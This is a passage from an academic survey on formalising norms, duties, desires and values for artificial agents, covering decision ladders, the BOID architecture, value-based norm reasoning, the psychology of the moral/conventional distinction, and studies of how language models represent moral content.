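In their view, people make the moral choice and the robot only carries it out. They make this choice open to inspection with a *decision ladder*, a diagram of the information, options and goals that lead to a decision. Their example is a robot whose user refuses medicine. If the medicine is critical and urgent, the robot gives it and calls support within a minute. If it is critical but less urgent, the robot has two hours. If it is not critical, such as a vitamin tablet, the robot accepts the refusal, but calls support after ten in a row. An auditor can trace each rule back to a decision to put either harm prevention or autonomy first.

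This is a good answer to the worry that nobody can find out where a rule came from. It would be better if the ladder also recorded why the stakeholders chose as they did. For example, many doctors and lawyers would object to giving medicine to a competent adult who refuses it, but the published rules do not mention competence. Townsend and colleagues leave collecting stakeholders' views for their ladders to future work. They also admit that people may miss some exceptions, and that someone still has to explain whether and how the system should rank its rules.

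The ladder doesn't help the robot with the builders either, because it is a record for people and the robot does not reason with it. This matters more for robots that do more kinds of task. Stakeholders can probably foresee most of the exceptions for a robot that only opens curtains, but a robot that also cooks, gives out medicine and greets visitors will meet many more situations for which nobody has written an exception.

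## Separate components for desires, duties and values

Several designs store an agent's desires and obligations in separate components and fix the order in which the components take effect. This helps when the agent meets a situation no rule covers, because the designer has already decided whether its duties come before its desires.

The best argument for this separation is that it makes an agent's priorities easier to check, change and explain, even if desires and duties have the same logic. Suppose the household robot has a single list of weighted values, and its owner wants to know whether it would ever put a user's wishes before a duty. She has to compare the weights and consider how they might combine. If the robot has separate components, she can look up a single setting and change it without rewriting any rules. The robot can also cite that setting when it explains that it kept the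 diagnosis private because it has a duty of confidentiality and its duties override requests.

Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, add that designers often cannot specify what an agent should do in every situation, so they need to describe its behaviour by general type. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, point out that separate components also have an engineering advantage, because a programmer can rebuild the inside of one without touching the others, as long as it still gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

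### The BOID architecture

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) presents the best-known design of this kind, which adds obligations to the belief-desire-intention model. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Obligations are motives from outside the agent, whereas desires are its own.

Each component contains conditional rules of the form *a* ↪ *w*. In the obligations component, this means "if *a*, then *w* is obligatory", and in the desires component it means "if *a*, then the agent wants *w*". The agent builds a set of propositions *E*, starting with what it observes. A rule is applicable if *E* contains *a* and does not contain ¬*w*. Applying the rule adds *w* to *E*, together with anything that follows logically. Every rule has a priority, and the agent repeatedly applies the highest-priority applicable rule until no applicable rule would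 add anything new. The final set is called an *extension*, and a planner looks for actions that would bring it about.

The order of the components determines the agent's type. Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six in which beliefs come first. An agent that put its desires before its beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. If it wanted a long holiday but could not get time off work, it would conclude that it was going on holiday anyway. An agent is *social* if its obligations override its desires and *selfish* if its desires override its obligations. It is *stable* if its existing intentions override both.

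One of their examples is about someone who wants to smoke in his office, which is a non-smoking area. Let *n* mean that the office is a non-smoking area and *s* that the agent smokes. The agent believes *n*, has the obligation *n* ↪ ¬*s*, and has an unconditional desire for *s*.

| Step | Social agent | Selfish agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the belief adds *n* | the belief adds *n* |
| 2 | the obligation adds ¬*s* | the desire adds *s* |
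| 3 | ¬*s* blocks the desire | *s* blocks the obligation |
| Result | {*n*, ¬*s*}: does not smoke | {*n*, *s*}: smokes |

The two agents have the same rules and logic, and only the order differs. The selfish agent knows about its obligation and violates it. Broersen and colleagues allow this deliberately, because they think an autonomous agent must be able to break a rule.

The components sort motives by where they come from, which does not match the division into moral, practical and social values. Cost, for example, is the same practical value in both the desire and obligation components. In one example, an agent desires cheap travel to a conference, and in another it has an obligation not to spend too much on the trip. A social agent would let any conflicting obligation override the desire for cheap travel, but it would put the obligation to save money ahead of its desire for a better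 hotel.

The obligations component is just as mixed. For the household robot, it would contain both "keep the diagnosis private" and "bow to guests". Broersen and colleagues treat a conflict between honesty and politeness as a conflict between two obligations, so the order of the components cannot settle it. The 2005 paper adds that conflicts within a component are not visible from outside. An owner who wants to know whether a moral duty prevails over a custom therefore has to look inside the component, and loses the main benefit of the design.

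### When one order is not enough

Dastani and van der Torre acknowledge that an agent may rank some obligations above some desires and other obligations below others. The household robot probably should do so. Confidentiality ought to override the user's wish for lively conversation, but the user's wish to get coffee quickly might reasonably override the customary bow. They solve this by dividing the components further. A designer could separate moral duties from customs and use the order "moral duties, desires, customs". This would work, but the designer would then have to decide which obligations are moral, a decision that a design based only on the source of a motive was supposed to avoid.

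Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, similarly proposes adding a component for general principles such as fairness and tolerance, but doesn't say how to formalise them. He points out that the moral content of a BOID agent comes entirely from its obligation rules, and so from the programmer who wrote them. A rule such as "you need to help your neighbour" is too specific, because someone would have to write another one for every similar situation.

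His slides also include a social agent whose order of priority leads it to an alarming result, drinking and driving. The agent ranks beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. It intends to go to a party. If it goes, it wants to drive and is obliged to drink with its friends. If it drives, it intends not to drink.

1. The intention to go adds "party". The intention not to drink is not applicable yet, because *E* does not contain "drive".
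2. The obligation to friends adds "drink".
3. The desire adds "drive".
4. The intention not to drink now meets its condition, but "drink" is already in *E* and blocks it.

The agent goes to the party, drinks and drives. Broersen is not certain this is an error, but most people would want the robot to do something else. Replacing the intention with a duty, "if you drive, do not drink", would not help, since "drink" would block it in the same way. The duty would work if the designer wrote it as "never both drink and drive", because once "drink" was in *E*, "do not drive" would follow and block the desire. So the outcome depends on both how the designer words each rule and the order of the components.

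The full version of BOID can consider several complete extensions before choosing one. Broersen and colleagues explain why with an example from earlier work, in which Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he has to tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob could give Al a reputation for being unreliable. An agent that compared only the two promises would miss this. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to choose among extensions, such as picking one at random or taking the one with the most desires, and admit that all have drawbacks.

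Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in *BIO Logical Agents*, rebuilt the approach in defeasible logic, where a stronger contrary rule can defeat a rule's conclusion. They define a social agent as one whose obligations prevail over its *intentions*, whereas Broersen and colleagues compare obligations with desires. Governatori and Rotolo found that this kind of social agent either requires more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks. This finding therefore does not count directly against an agent whose obligations override only its desires.

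Suppose a robot intends to take the shortest route to the kitchen, which goes through a room where a baby is sleeping, and it has a duty not to wake the baby. If the duty cancels only the conclusion "the robot wakes the baby", the robot still intends to take a route that will wake the baby. To avoid this, it has to trace the conclusion back to the intentions that produced it and work out which ones to give up. The number of possible combinations of intentions to give up grows quickly with the number of intentions.

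### A logic for values without desires

In a footnote to *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini (2021) also separates the sources of motivation. He divides an agent's goals into those based on desires or physiological needs and those based on ethical considerations, moral values and norms. The paper formalises only the second group.

In his logic, an agent ranks the worlds that it considers possible by the values they satisfy. If Sat(*w*) is the set of the agent's values that world *w* satisfies, then:

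*v* is at least as good as *w* if and only if Sat(*w*) ⊆ Sat(*v*)

This is Kratzer's test for ranking worlds, with values in place of an ideal, so it doesn't use weights either. The agent can rationally choose any outcome that no other outcome beats.

Lorini's main example involves two robots and a battery charger blocked by an obstacle. Each robot has two values, keeping its own battery charged and not exploiting the other robot. Letting the other robot remove the obstacle alone counts as exploitation. Robot 1 can charge only if somebody removes the obstacle, so it can satisfy both values only by removing the obstacle itself, alone or with robot 2. As long as this is possible, it cannot rationally choose otherwise.

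Not exploiting others is a moral value, but a charged battery is about as close as a robot comes to having a physiological need. The example therefore already includes a practical motive, which Lorini classifies as a value. This is harmless here because the two values are compatible. The result changes if we give robot 1 a desire to avoid effort and treat it as a third value:

| Outcome | Battery charged | No exploitation | No effort |
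| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot 1 removes the obstacle | yes | yes | no |
| Robot 2 removes it alone | yes | no | yes |
| Nobody removes it | no | yes | yes |

Each outcome now satisfies two values, and none satisfies all the values that another does and at least one more. Exploiting robot 2 has become a rational choice just because robot 1 is lazy. Lorini plans a variant that counts the values each world satisfies, but it would not help here, because all three outcomes would tie. Adding a value to his current logic can create a preference between outcomes that satisfy the same values, or make ranked outcomes incomparable, but it can never rank two outcomes that each satisfy a value the other does not. A designer who kept adding practical desires as values would probably end up with an agent that could rank very few outcomes.

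To add desires properly, the logic would need a separate operator for them and a rule for combining their ranking of worlds with the ranking by values. The simplest rule is lexical priority, under which desires affect the choice only between worlds that satisfy exactly the same values. Robot 1 would then have to remove the obstacle, but it could choose the easiest way to do so. Desires still couldn't be used to rank worlds whose values conflict, even if one world was much more pleasant. The least important value would also override the strongest desire. This is reasonable if the value concerns exploitation, but less so if the designer has entered bowing as a value.

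### Norms justified by values

BOID and Lorini's logic both take the agent's basic motives as given. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) argues that the agent should be able to justify them. It objects that a belief-desire-intention system can explain why a desire is currently active, but not why the agent has it. In its model, values provide reasons both for having goals and for following norms. An agent that knows which values a norm serves can break the norm when following it would defeat those values. For example, bollards that keep cars out of a park to protect visitors would also keep out an ambulance coming for a visitor who has had a heart attack.

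The norms an agent can justify depend on how it ranks its values. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the grasshopper plays all summer and asks the ant for food in winter. Bench-Capon and Modgil show that ranking justice above the grasshopper's life supports a norm against feeding it. If mercy ranks above justice, the ant may have to grant the first request but no later ones.

Their most detailed case of breaking a norm concerns the British rule of driving on the left, which they take to serve two values, progress and safety. A stationary obstruction blocks a driver's lane while another car is approaching, and both cars could stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 combinations of actions.

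| What the driver does | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Continues or slows down | he hits the obstruction and loses both progress and safety |
| Stops | he is safe but makes no progress |
| Changes lane, and the other car stops | he makes progress, and the other driver loses some |
| Changes lane, and the other car continues or slows down | the cars collide head-on |
| Mounts the pavement | he may hit pedestrians |

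If the driver keeps to the left, he loses at least his progress. Whether he should change lane depends on how much he values progress compared with safety, and on whether he trusts the other driver to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil think most people would obey the rule and wait. If no car is coming, he can change lane without risk, which is better than waiting or driving on the pavement. He can therefore use his values to decide both whether and how to break the rule.

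A written exception, such as "unless the lane is blocked and the other lane is clear", could have the same effect, and Bench-Capon and Modgil recommend recording the result as an exception once someone has worked it out. But they argue that an agent needs another way to decide when nobody has written the exception yet. Such a method would help the curtain robot with the unexpected builders, provided that it knew the curtain rule was there to protect privacy.

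Practical goals fit easily into this model. Progress is a practical value that, along with safety, justifies the traffic rule. Customs belong among the norms rather than the values. Safety and progress explain why everyone should drive on the same side, but not why it should be the left. Similarly, courtesy is a reason to greet guests in the way they expect, whether with a bow or a handshake.

The main difficulty is deciding which rankings of values are acceptable. A driver who ranks progress above everything else could use the same reasoning to justify pulling out in front of an oncoming car. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving acceptable rankings from court decisions or moral stories, and expect a society will often accept more than one.

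*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* uses values to choose norms for a group. The designer gives each agent goals that express its values in a particular context. For gender equality, the goal might be equal pay and career advancement at work, and an even division of chores at home. As in Wyner and colleagues' model, a more important value has a higher threshold, but here the threshold determines when the agent acts rather than which propositions it rejects. An agent that cares deeply about economic equality tries to change things even when inequality is moderate, while another acts only when it is severe.

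The agents then predict what would happen under a proposed norm, by formal analysis or simulation, and check how far the outcome satisfies their goals. They could use voting, argumentation or negotiation to agree on a set of norms. On this view, whether a norm is moral depends only on its effects.

A practical goal such as "coffee arrives within five minutes" can be handled in the same way as equality, because both can be satisfied to a degree. It could also help to justify a norm, such as a rule about who may use the kitchen first. Customs are harder to handle. If guests would be equally happy with a bow or a handshake, the two norms score the same, and the agents have no reason to keep the one they already have. To give them one, the designer would have to count the confusion of switching as an outcome. It is hard to know how well any of this would work, because the proposal is a position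 paper with no implementation.

### Norm-aware agents in practice

In their 2026 work on norm-aware agents, Winikoff and colleagues provide a method that programmers can use with existing agent languages. The method turns each norm into a separate goal with three plans: conform, violate, or do nothing if the norm does not apply. It then links this goal to the step in the agent's ordinary plans where the norm becomes relevant.

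One example is a commuter who can walk, drive, share a ride or take the train. Train passengers must have a ticket or pay a fine. The agent prefers faster options and, among equally fast ones, the cheapest. If the agent values sustainability, it treats the train as if it were as fast as driving. On the example's cost scale, sharing a ride costs 3, driving costs 2 and a ticket costs 1. The expected fine is 1.5, which allows for the chance of not being caught.

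The agent also multiplies the ticket price by a factor for its attitude to spending on the public good. With a factor of 0.5, a ticket priced at 1 counts as 0.5, so the agent buys it. With a factor of 2, the ticket counts as 2, so the agent knowingly travels without one. If driving becomes cheaper than both the ticket and the expected fine, the agent drives. An agent that did not know about the norm would treat the train as free.

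This method keeps some of the benefits of separate components. When Winikoff and colleagues added a rule about concession cards, they wrote a new set of plans, adjusted the link and changed the definition of a passenger, but did not have to change anything else. This is only one small example, but it supports the argument that separate components are easier to maintain.

However, this agent has no general rule that puts obligations before desires. In the example, it weighs the fine, the fare and its public spirit on one scale, and conforms to the norm only if that comes out better than violating it. The method allows any preferences that are not circular, so a designer could instead make the agent always prefer to conform, which would be wise for a rule about confidentiality.

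The example also shows how easily a social value can be left out of a decision. Winikoff and colleagues list "reputation loss" as a consequence of travelling without a ticket, but their preference rules compare options only by speed and cost, so disapproval from everyone on the train would not change the agent's choice.

### Politeness that is both wanted and owed

Some motives belong in two components. Suppose the household robot has a duty to be polite to guests and also a desire to be polite, because its user enjoys a well-mannered household. A BOID designer can put a rule for bowing in each component. When a guest arrives, the rule with the higher priority adds the bow and the other adds nothing. This avoids the double counting that would occur if a designer entered politeness twice in a weighted list.

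The explanation is less satisfactory, because a social robot would attribute its bow to duty and a selfish robot would attribute it to desire, even though both have both motives. In Dastani and van der Torre's version, a rule is not applicable if its conclusion is already in the set, so a record of the applied rules would show only one motive. A guest might care whether the robot bowed gladly or because it had to. The designer could fix this by having the robot report every rule that supports the bow, including those it did not apply.

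How politeness is classified also affects the robot's behaviour when another motive conflicts with it. If the user is in a hurry and wants the robot to skip the greeting, a social robot bows anyway. A selfish robot skips the bow if politeness is only an obligation. If politeness is also a desire, the selfish robot has two conflicting desires, and the order of its components can't determine which one it follows.

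A desire to be polite does little to settle a conflict between duties. Suppose a guest asks what the robot thinks of a terrible cake, and the robot has equally strong duties to be honest and to be polite. It constructs one extension in which it is honest and another in which it is polite. Its desire to be polite cannot change the honest extension, which already contains "not polite". The desire makes a difference only if the designer tells the robot to choose the extension with the most desires.

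Bench-Capon and Modgil's model handles politeness more naturally, treating it as a value and "bow to guests" as a norm that serves it. The robot wants to be polite in the sense that it ranks politeness highly, and it has a duty to bow because the norm requires it. If a guest finds bowing offensive, the robot can choose not to bow for the sake of politeness, whereas both BOID rules would still lead it to bow.

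The disadvantage is that a robot that didn't value politeness would have no reason to bow, unless bowing served another value or the robot wanted to avoid disapproval. A social BOID agent would bow simply because it was obliged to. Designers would probably want that guarantee when the duty concerns the user's diagnosis, but they may not need it for bowing.

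## Whether moral rules differ in kind from conventions

A designer who wants an agent's moral duties to override customs has to decide which of its rules are moral. Psychologists have had a test for this since the 1970s, and their results are the main evidence that people treat moral rules as a separate kind. A common formal language should mark the difference if that evidence is sound. Otherwise, the designer needs to know which parts of the distinction are still supported.

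### Turiel's test

The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed the test because he disagreed with his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, about young children. Kohlberg thought that children under about six call an act wrong simply because adults punish it. Turiel thought they could already tell hitting someone from breaking a dress code. He borrowed criteria from philosophers who had tried to define morality. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, summarise how researchers in his tradition contrast the two kinds of rule:

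| Criterion | Moral rule | Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seriousness | violations are usually more serious | violations are usually less serious |
| Authority | the act is wrong even if someone in charge allows it | someone in charge can suspend or change the rule |
| Generality | the rule holds in other places and times | the rule often holds only locally |
| Justification | people cite harm, injustice or rights | people cite local rules or the smooth running of the group |

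In a typical study, an experimenter tells a child a short story about a pupil who pushes another off a swing, or one who comes to school in pyjamas. The experimenter asks whether this was wrong, whether it would be wrong if the teacher had no rule against it, whether it would be wrong at another school, and why. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, a survey of this research for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich explain that researchers use the answers about authority and generality to classify the child's judgement as moral or conventional.

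Researchers ran many such studies between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Participants typically said that hitting and stealing were wrong everywhere, even if a teacher allowed them, and gave the harm as their reason. They said that chewing gum in class, or calling a teacher by her first name, was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children answered this way by age four. Later studies found the same pattern in several countries and religions, and in autistic children. Kohlberg was therefore wrong to think that young children have only one idea of wrongness.

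It is less clear that the test identifies moral judgements in general. The experimenters chose acts they already considered obvious examples of each kind, and philosophers had never agreed that Turiel's criteria define morality. Machery and Stich describe a defence that does not need an agreed definition. Scientists can start with obvious samples of gold, find out what they have in common, and use those properties to classify new samples. Psychologists could do the same for moral judgements, but only if the criteria reliably occur together. Cases in which a judgement meets some criteria but not others are therefore the main evidence against the distinction.

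Seriousness seems to be the weakest criterion. In work presented at a 2002 conference, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker found that when moral and conventional violations were matched for how serious they seemed, children failed to distinguish them and tended to consider the conventional behaviour more obligatory. Turiel's followers also give little weight to how much blame people assign, because people disapprove of every kind of rule-breaking.

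### Harmless acts that people condemn

Richard Shweder and colleagues (1987) interviewed orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups condemned a man for kicking a sleeping dog. The Hindus also considered it a serious offence for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, but the Americans saw nothing wrong with this. It was a moral offence by Shweder's version of the test, even though it does no obvious harm.

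Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Hindus did see a harm, because they believed that the father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken so soon after his death. On this reading, the two groups agree that harming people is wrong but disagree about the effects of eating chicken.

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (1993) asked participants whether anyone was hurt in stories such as one where a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In both Brazil and the United States, people of lower social status were more likely to treat such acts as moral violations. But the researchers asked whether someone should stop or punish the act, and did not ask about authority. This is a poor test of whether people see a violation as moral, because they punish breaches of convention too. More recently, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked Mongolian and Chinese participants questions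 closer to Turiel's. Many acts that participants called harmless still met the criteria for moral violations.

Even table manners can meet some of the criteria for moral rules. Shaun Nichols (2002) described a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. American students said this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, but they did not say it would be wrong in other places. Nichols concluded that strong feelings such as disgust make a rule seem independent of authority. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment and added a question about harm. They found that 71% of participants thought the spitting affected the other guests badly, and these participants were more likely to say that the hosts' permission made no difference. Harm may therefore explain the result better than disgust.

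However, the guests' distress depends partly on local expectations. In a later paper, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin distinguish harms of this sort from those that would occur under any rules. Wearing pyjamas to school may upset people, but only because they expect other clothes, whereas torturing a puppy would hurt it whatever the community thought. A botched greeting causes the first kind of harm. A model therefore can't separate moral rules from customs by harm alone. It also has to represent whether the harm would remain if people's expectations changed.

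In Turiel's own research, many American students said that incest was wrong in every country and under any law, but they appealed to nature, religion or custom rather than harm. Their judgements met the criteria for authority and generality but lacked the expected justification. Turiel and his colleagues reserved the word "moral" for clearer cases. This usage is reasonable, but it means the test no longer determines what counts as moral.

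### Harms that authority seems to excuse

Kelly and colleagues looked for the opposite exception, a harmful act that people accept if someone in charge permits it. They noticed that the harmful acts in earlier experiments were all schoolyard examples, even when the participants were convicted murderers. They therefore wrote stories about adults and tested them on 1,635 anonymous volunteers through a website. Each participant read two versions of one story and said after each whether the act was OK and how bad it was.

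In one story, a teacher spanks a boy who repeatedly hits other children. Her principal and the law allow spanking in one version and forbid it in the other. In another story, a sergeant physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations, with or without the Pentagon's permission. The last column below, calculated from the other two figures, gives the smallest possible share of people who condemned the act when it was prohibited but accepted it when it was not.

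| Act | OK if not prohibited | OK if prohibited | Condemners who changed their minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% | at least 54% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% | at least 44% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% | at least 41% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% | at least 17% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% | at least 14% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% | at least 10% |

These shifts are hard to reconcile with the claim that people consider harm wrong whatever the authorities say. But in four of the six cases, a majority condemned the act even when no one had prohibited it, so the shifts do not show that most people defer to authority.

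Other stories varied the time or place. Many participants said it was acceptable to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Answers about slavery differed much less, with 11% accepting it in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South. Kelly and colleagues expected the last story, about eating dead relatives at a funeral, to provoke strong feelings, but 74% accepted the practice in foreign cultures and 56% in Northern California. This counts against Nichols's view that strong feelings lead people to apply a rule everywhere.

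The exact percentages deserve some caution because the participants were volunteers who found the survey online, and in most of the stories their answers depended on which version they read first. The stories also give reasons in favour of the harm. The boy had been hitting other children, and most people in the military believed that the interrogations helped the trainees. Turiel's clearest cases are harms without any strong conflicting concern, so his defenders can argue that these stories are not a fair test. This reply defends the criteria only for simple cases, and an agent will often face complicated ones.

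Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) ran a modified version of the study and asked people to explain their answers. They concluded that people do treat a harmful act as wrong regardless of authority if it also involves injustice or violates someone's rights. A volunteer commando put through a rough interrogation, for example, may be harmed but suffer no injustice. Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered these criticisms in *On the Morality of Harm*. Daniel Fessler and colleagues then collected judgements in seven societies, and in 2015 reported that people considered harmful acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. Piazza and Sousa disputed this result too, again arguing that injustice makes a difference.

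Machery and Stich conclude that it is "very much an open question" whether the criteria pick out a real psychological kind. They also think researchers need better studies to decide whether harm is central to morality in every culture. Stich co-wrote the 2007 challenge, so he isn't neutral, but the entry presents the replies fairly. Sackris goes further in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, arguing that recent research has led many to deny that moral judgement is a distinctive kind.

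Nicholas Southwood (2011), in an article also called *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, offers a philosophical account that does not depend on Turiel's criteria. He argues that moral and conventional judgements differ in whether social practices are part of their grounds, not in the form or subject matter of the rule. The robot's user might think bowing is required because people there bow, but could have reasons other than local practice for thinking the diagnosis is private. This seems closer to the distinction a modeller needs, since the same rule could be moral for one person and conventional for another.

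### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

Alternatively, moral rules may be social norms to which people give a special status. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues develop a view of this sort in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They want AI systems to behave appropriately in settings as different as comedy writing and customer service.

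In their theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. Behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it, or discourages its opposite, throughout a large group of people who are mostly strangers. So a habit that only one family enforces, such as taking turns to cook, is not a norm in this sense.

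Under this definition, a norm depends on people sanctioning those who break it, so it can survive even when many people do. Bowing is a norm if everyone frowns at hosts who forget to bow, even if half of them forget. If everyone bows but nobody minds when someone doesn't, it is only a convention. A program that learned norms only by counting how often people bow would get both cases wrong.

According to Leibo and colleagues, calling a norm moral means claiming that it takes precedence over other norms and applies widely. People treat such norms as unconditional. On this theory, children say hitting would be wrong even without a rule because they have learned to treat the norm against hitting as having no exceptions. Turiel would explain the same answer by saying that children can see for themselves that hitting hurts. The studies with children fit both explanations.

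The two views have different consequences for an agent in a group whose sanctions favour harm. Suppose a robot had learned its norms on a cargo ship 300 years ago, where almost everyone thought whipping was a proper punishment. If it had learned only from the crew's sanctions, it would have learned to approve of whipping. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared standards of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. They also leave open whether some norms are not arbitrary, meaning that a group could not just as well have replaced them with others. A ban on unprovoked violence is an obvious candidate.

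*Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how well language models handle norms, reports that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. Its examples include dress codes and greeting rituals, which have no direct effect on a group's welfare. This explains how a useless custom can last. But groups can enforce useful rules too, so enforcement doesn't show that a rule is arbitrary.

An agent that learns from sanctions also faces a practical problem, because a sanction often does not reveal which rule someone broke. If a guest frowns, the robot may have bowed badly or served bad coffee. Some violations bring no sanction at all, so a robot should not treat silence as approval. A guest may find its greeting rude and still do nothing. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) describes tests of whether language models can predict how an observer will respond to a violation. The possible responses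 include doing nothing, gossip, confrontation and praise, and the observer may be a relative or close friend of the violator, an acquaintance or a stranger.

### Standards that come with a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, focus more on which norms should govern a particular system than on what makes a norm moral. They reject the common aim of satisfying the preferences of a user, or of humanity as a whole, partly because representing preferences by a single number overlooks the possibility that some values have no common measure. They argue that an AI system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A narrow tool would follow criteria specific to its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

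The standards of a role need not be moral. A household robot's role includes keeping secrets, greeting guests properly and making decent coffee. Failing at any of these makes it a worse household robot, though only the first failure clearly wrongs someone. The standards of a role apply regardless of what anyone wants at the moment, like the club rules in Foot's argument about etiquette. A designer can therefore put all three in one specification without deciding which are moral.

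Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against confusing a judgement about one norm with an overall preference. Raters who compare two chatbot replies may choose the more polite one even though it is less accurate, and a single vote does not record this. Asking separately about politeness and accuracy would keep the two standards apart.

The weakness of this approach is that some roles have bad standards. A company might consider intimidation part of a debt collector's job. Negotiation with everyone affected, including the debtors, would probably remove that standard. But most people would still object to it even if the debtors were persuaded to accept it. This raises a version of Turiel's question about authority, which is whether agreement can make a harmful practice acceptable.

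### Tests on language models

Language models learn about norms from text, without a designer writing each rule. If a model already distinguishes moral violations from conventional ones, designers could use it to classify an agent's rules. Recent studies provide only indirect evidence that models make this distinction.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of 14 models. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each of five areas of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As a control, they used a similar set of conventional violations, citing Turiel's distinction between moral rules and conventions. For each area, they subtracted the average activations for the contrasting scenarios from those for the moral ones,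 which gave a direction in the model's activations that represents that area. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled for moral content.

In the seven models not yet trained to follow instructions, moral content was separable from the conventional baseline in all 35 combinations of model and area. These models had therefore learned some version of the distinction just from predicting text. Training to follow instructions sometimes made the distinction more consistent. In the smaller Llama model, for example, moral content scored below the conventional baseline in 33% of layers before this training but only 4% afterwards.

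However, the separation was often weak. The researchers report only that every combination scored above 0.55, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and they used whichever layer of the model gave the best separation. They also count respect for authority and sanctity as moral, whereas Turiel would class many violations of these as conventional. The models may distinguish the topics of the scenarios without treating moral rules as independent of authority.

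Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models keep moral value separate from grammatical and economic value. Their results matter for a designer who wants to combine moral and practical values, though they did not test conventions. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, such as selling fake cancer medicine or donating a kidney. They made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors, and another four that mentioned objects of different prices, such as a cheap or expensive watch that the speaker noticed on a nurse's wrist.

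People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for the model Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of one about paying for clean water at 9.29. The closed commercial models did not confuse grammar with morality, but morality still affected some of their ratings of economic value. The correlation between ratings of economic value and morality was 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for Qwen, although the objects had nothing to do with the actions. The reverse effect was small, so moral ratings stayed close to people's.

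The researchers then reversed the moral component of Qwen's activations while it rated prices. The correlation between its ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which suggests that moral content had been interfering with the ratings. If asked to score coffee for taste, such a model might give a lower score because a cruel person had made the coffee. But these models are smaller or older than the best now available, so the problem may be less severe in practice.

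In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants compared explanations by people and by a language model of why acts were wrong. Some acts were moral violations, such as punching a boy in the face, and others were conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. On a scale from −5 to 5, where negative scores favoured the model, the median was −0.90 for moral violations and −0.40 for conventional ones. The model explained both kinds well, but it could have done so without treating them differently.

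A more direct test would be to ask models Turiel's questions about authority and place. Researchers already give models stories from this literature. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes how GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 respond to harmless taboo acts. Researchers could easily add the question "What if everyone there allowed it?" The stories would have to be new, because psychology papers about the swing and the pyjamas may be in a model's training data.

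### The disputed features as fields on a rule

For a modeller, each disputed feature can become an extra field on a rule. Suppose every rule for the household robot has this form:

*r* = ⟨condition, action, scope, waivers, rank⟩

The scope is where the rule applies, and the waivers are the people who can suspend it. The robot has to follow the rule if the condition is true, the robot is within the scope, and none of those people has suspended the rule. If two such rules conflict, the robot follows the one with the higher rank.

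| Field | "Bow to guests" | "Keep the diagnosis private" | What could happen without the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | the user's country | everywhere | the robot bows abroad, where guests expect a handshake |
| Waivers | the user, or the guest | the user only | the robot reveals the diagnosis because an important guest says it may |
| Rank | low | high | the robot bows to a guest who has collapsed before calling for help |

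A designer could write all of this with the "unless" clauses of SLEEC rules, for example "bow, unless the guest asks you not to", but would have to add the clause to every rule about manners and might forget one. Changing a field also changes what the robot does, unlike changing a SLEEC label such as "cultural".

The waivers need to list who can waive a rule, rather than record only whether the rule depends on authority. Confidentiality is a moral matter, yet the user can consent to disclosure. It differs from bowing because the user's doctor, employer or host cannot consent for them. A list can also represent both the Pentagon's permission and the trainees' consent in Kelly and colleagues' military story, which varied the permission but not the consent, though many people might care more about the consent.

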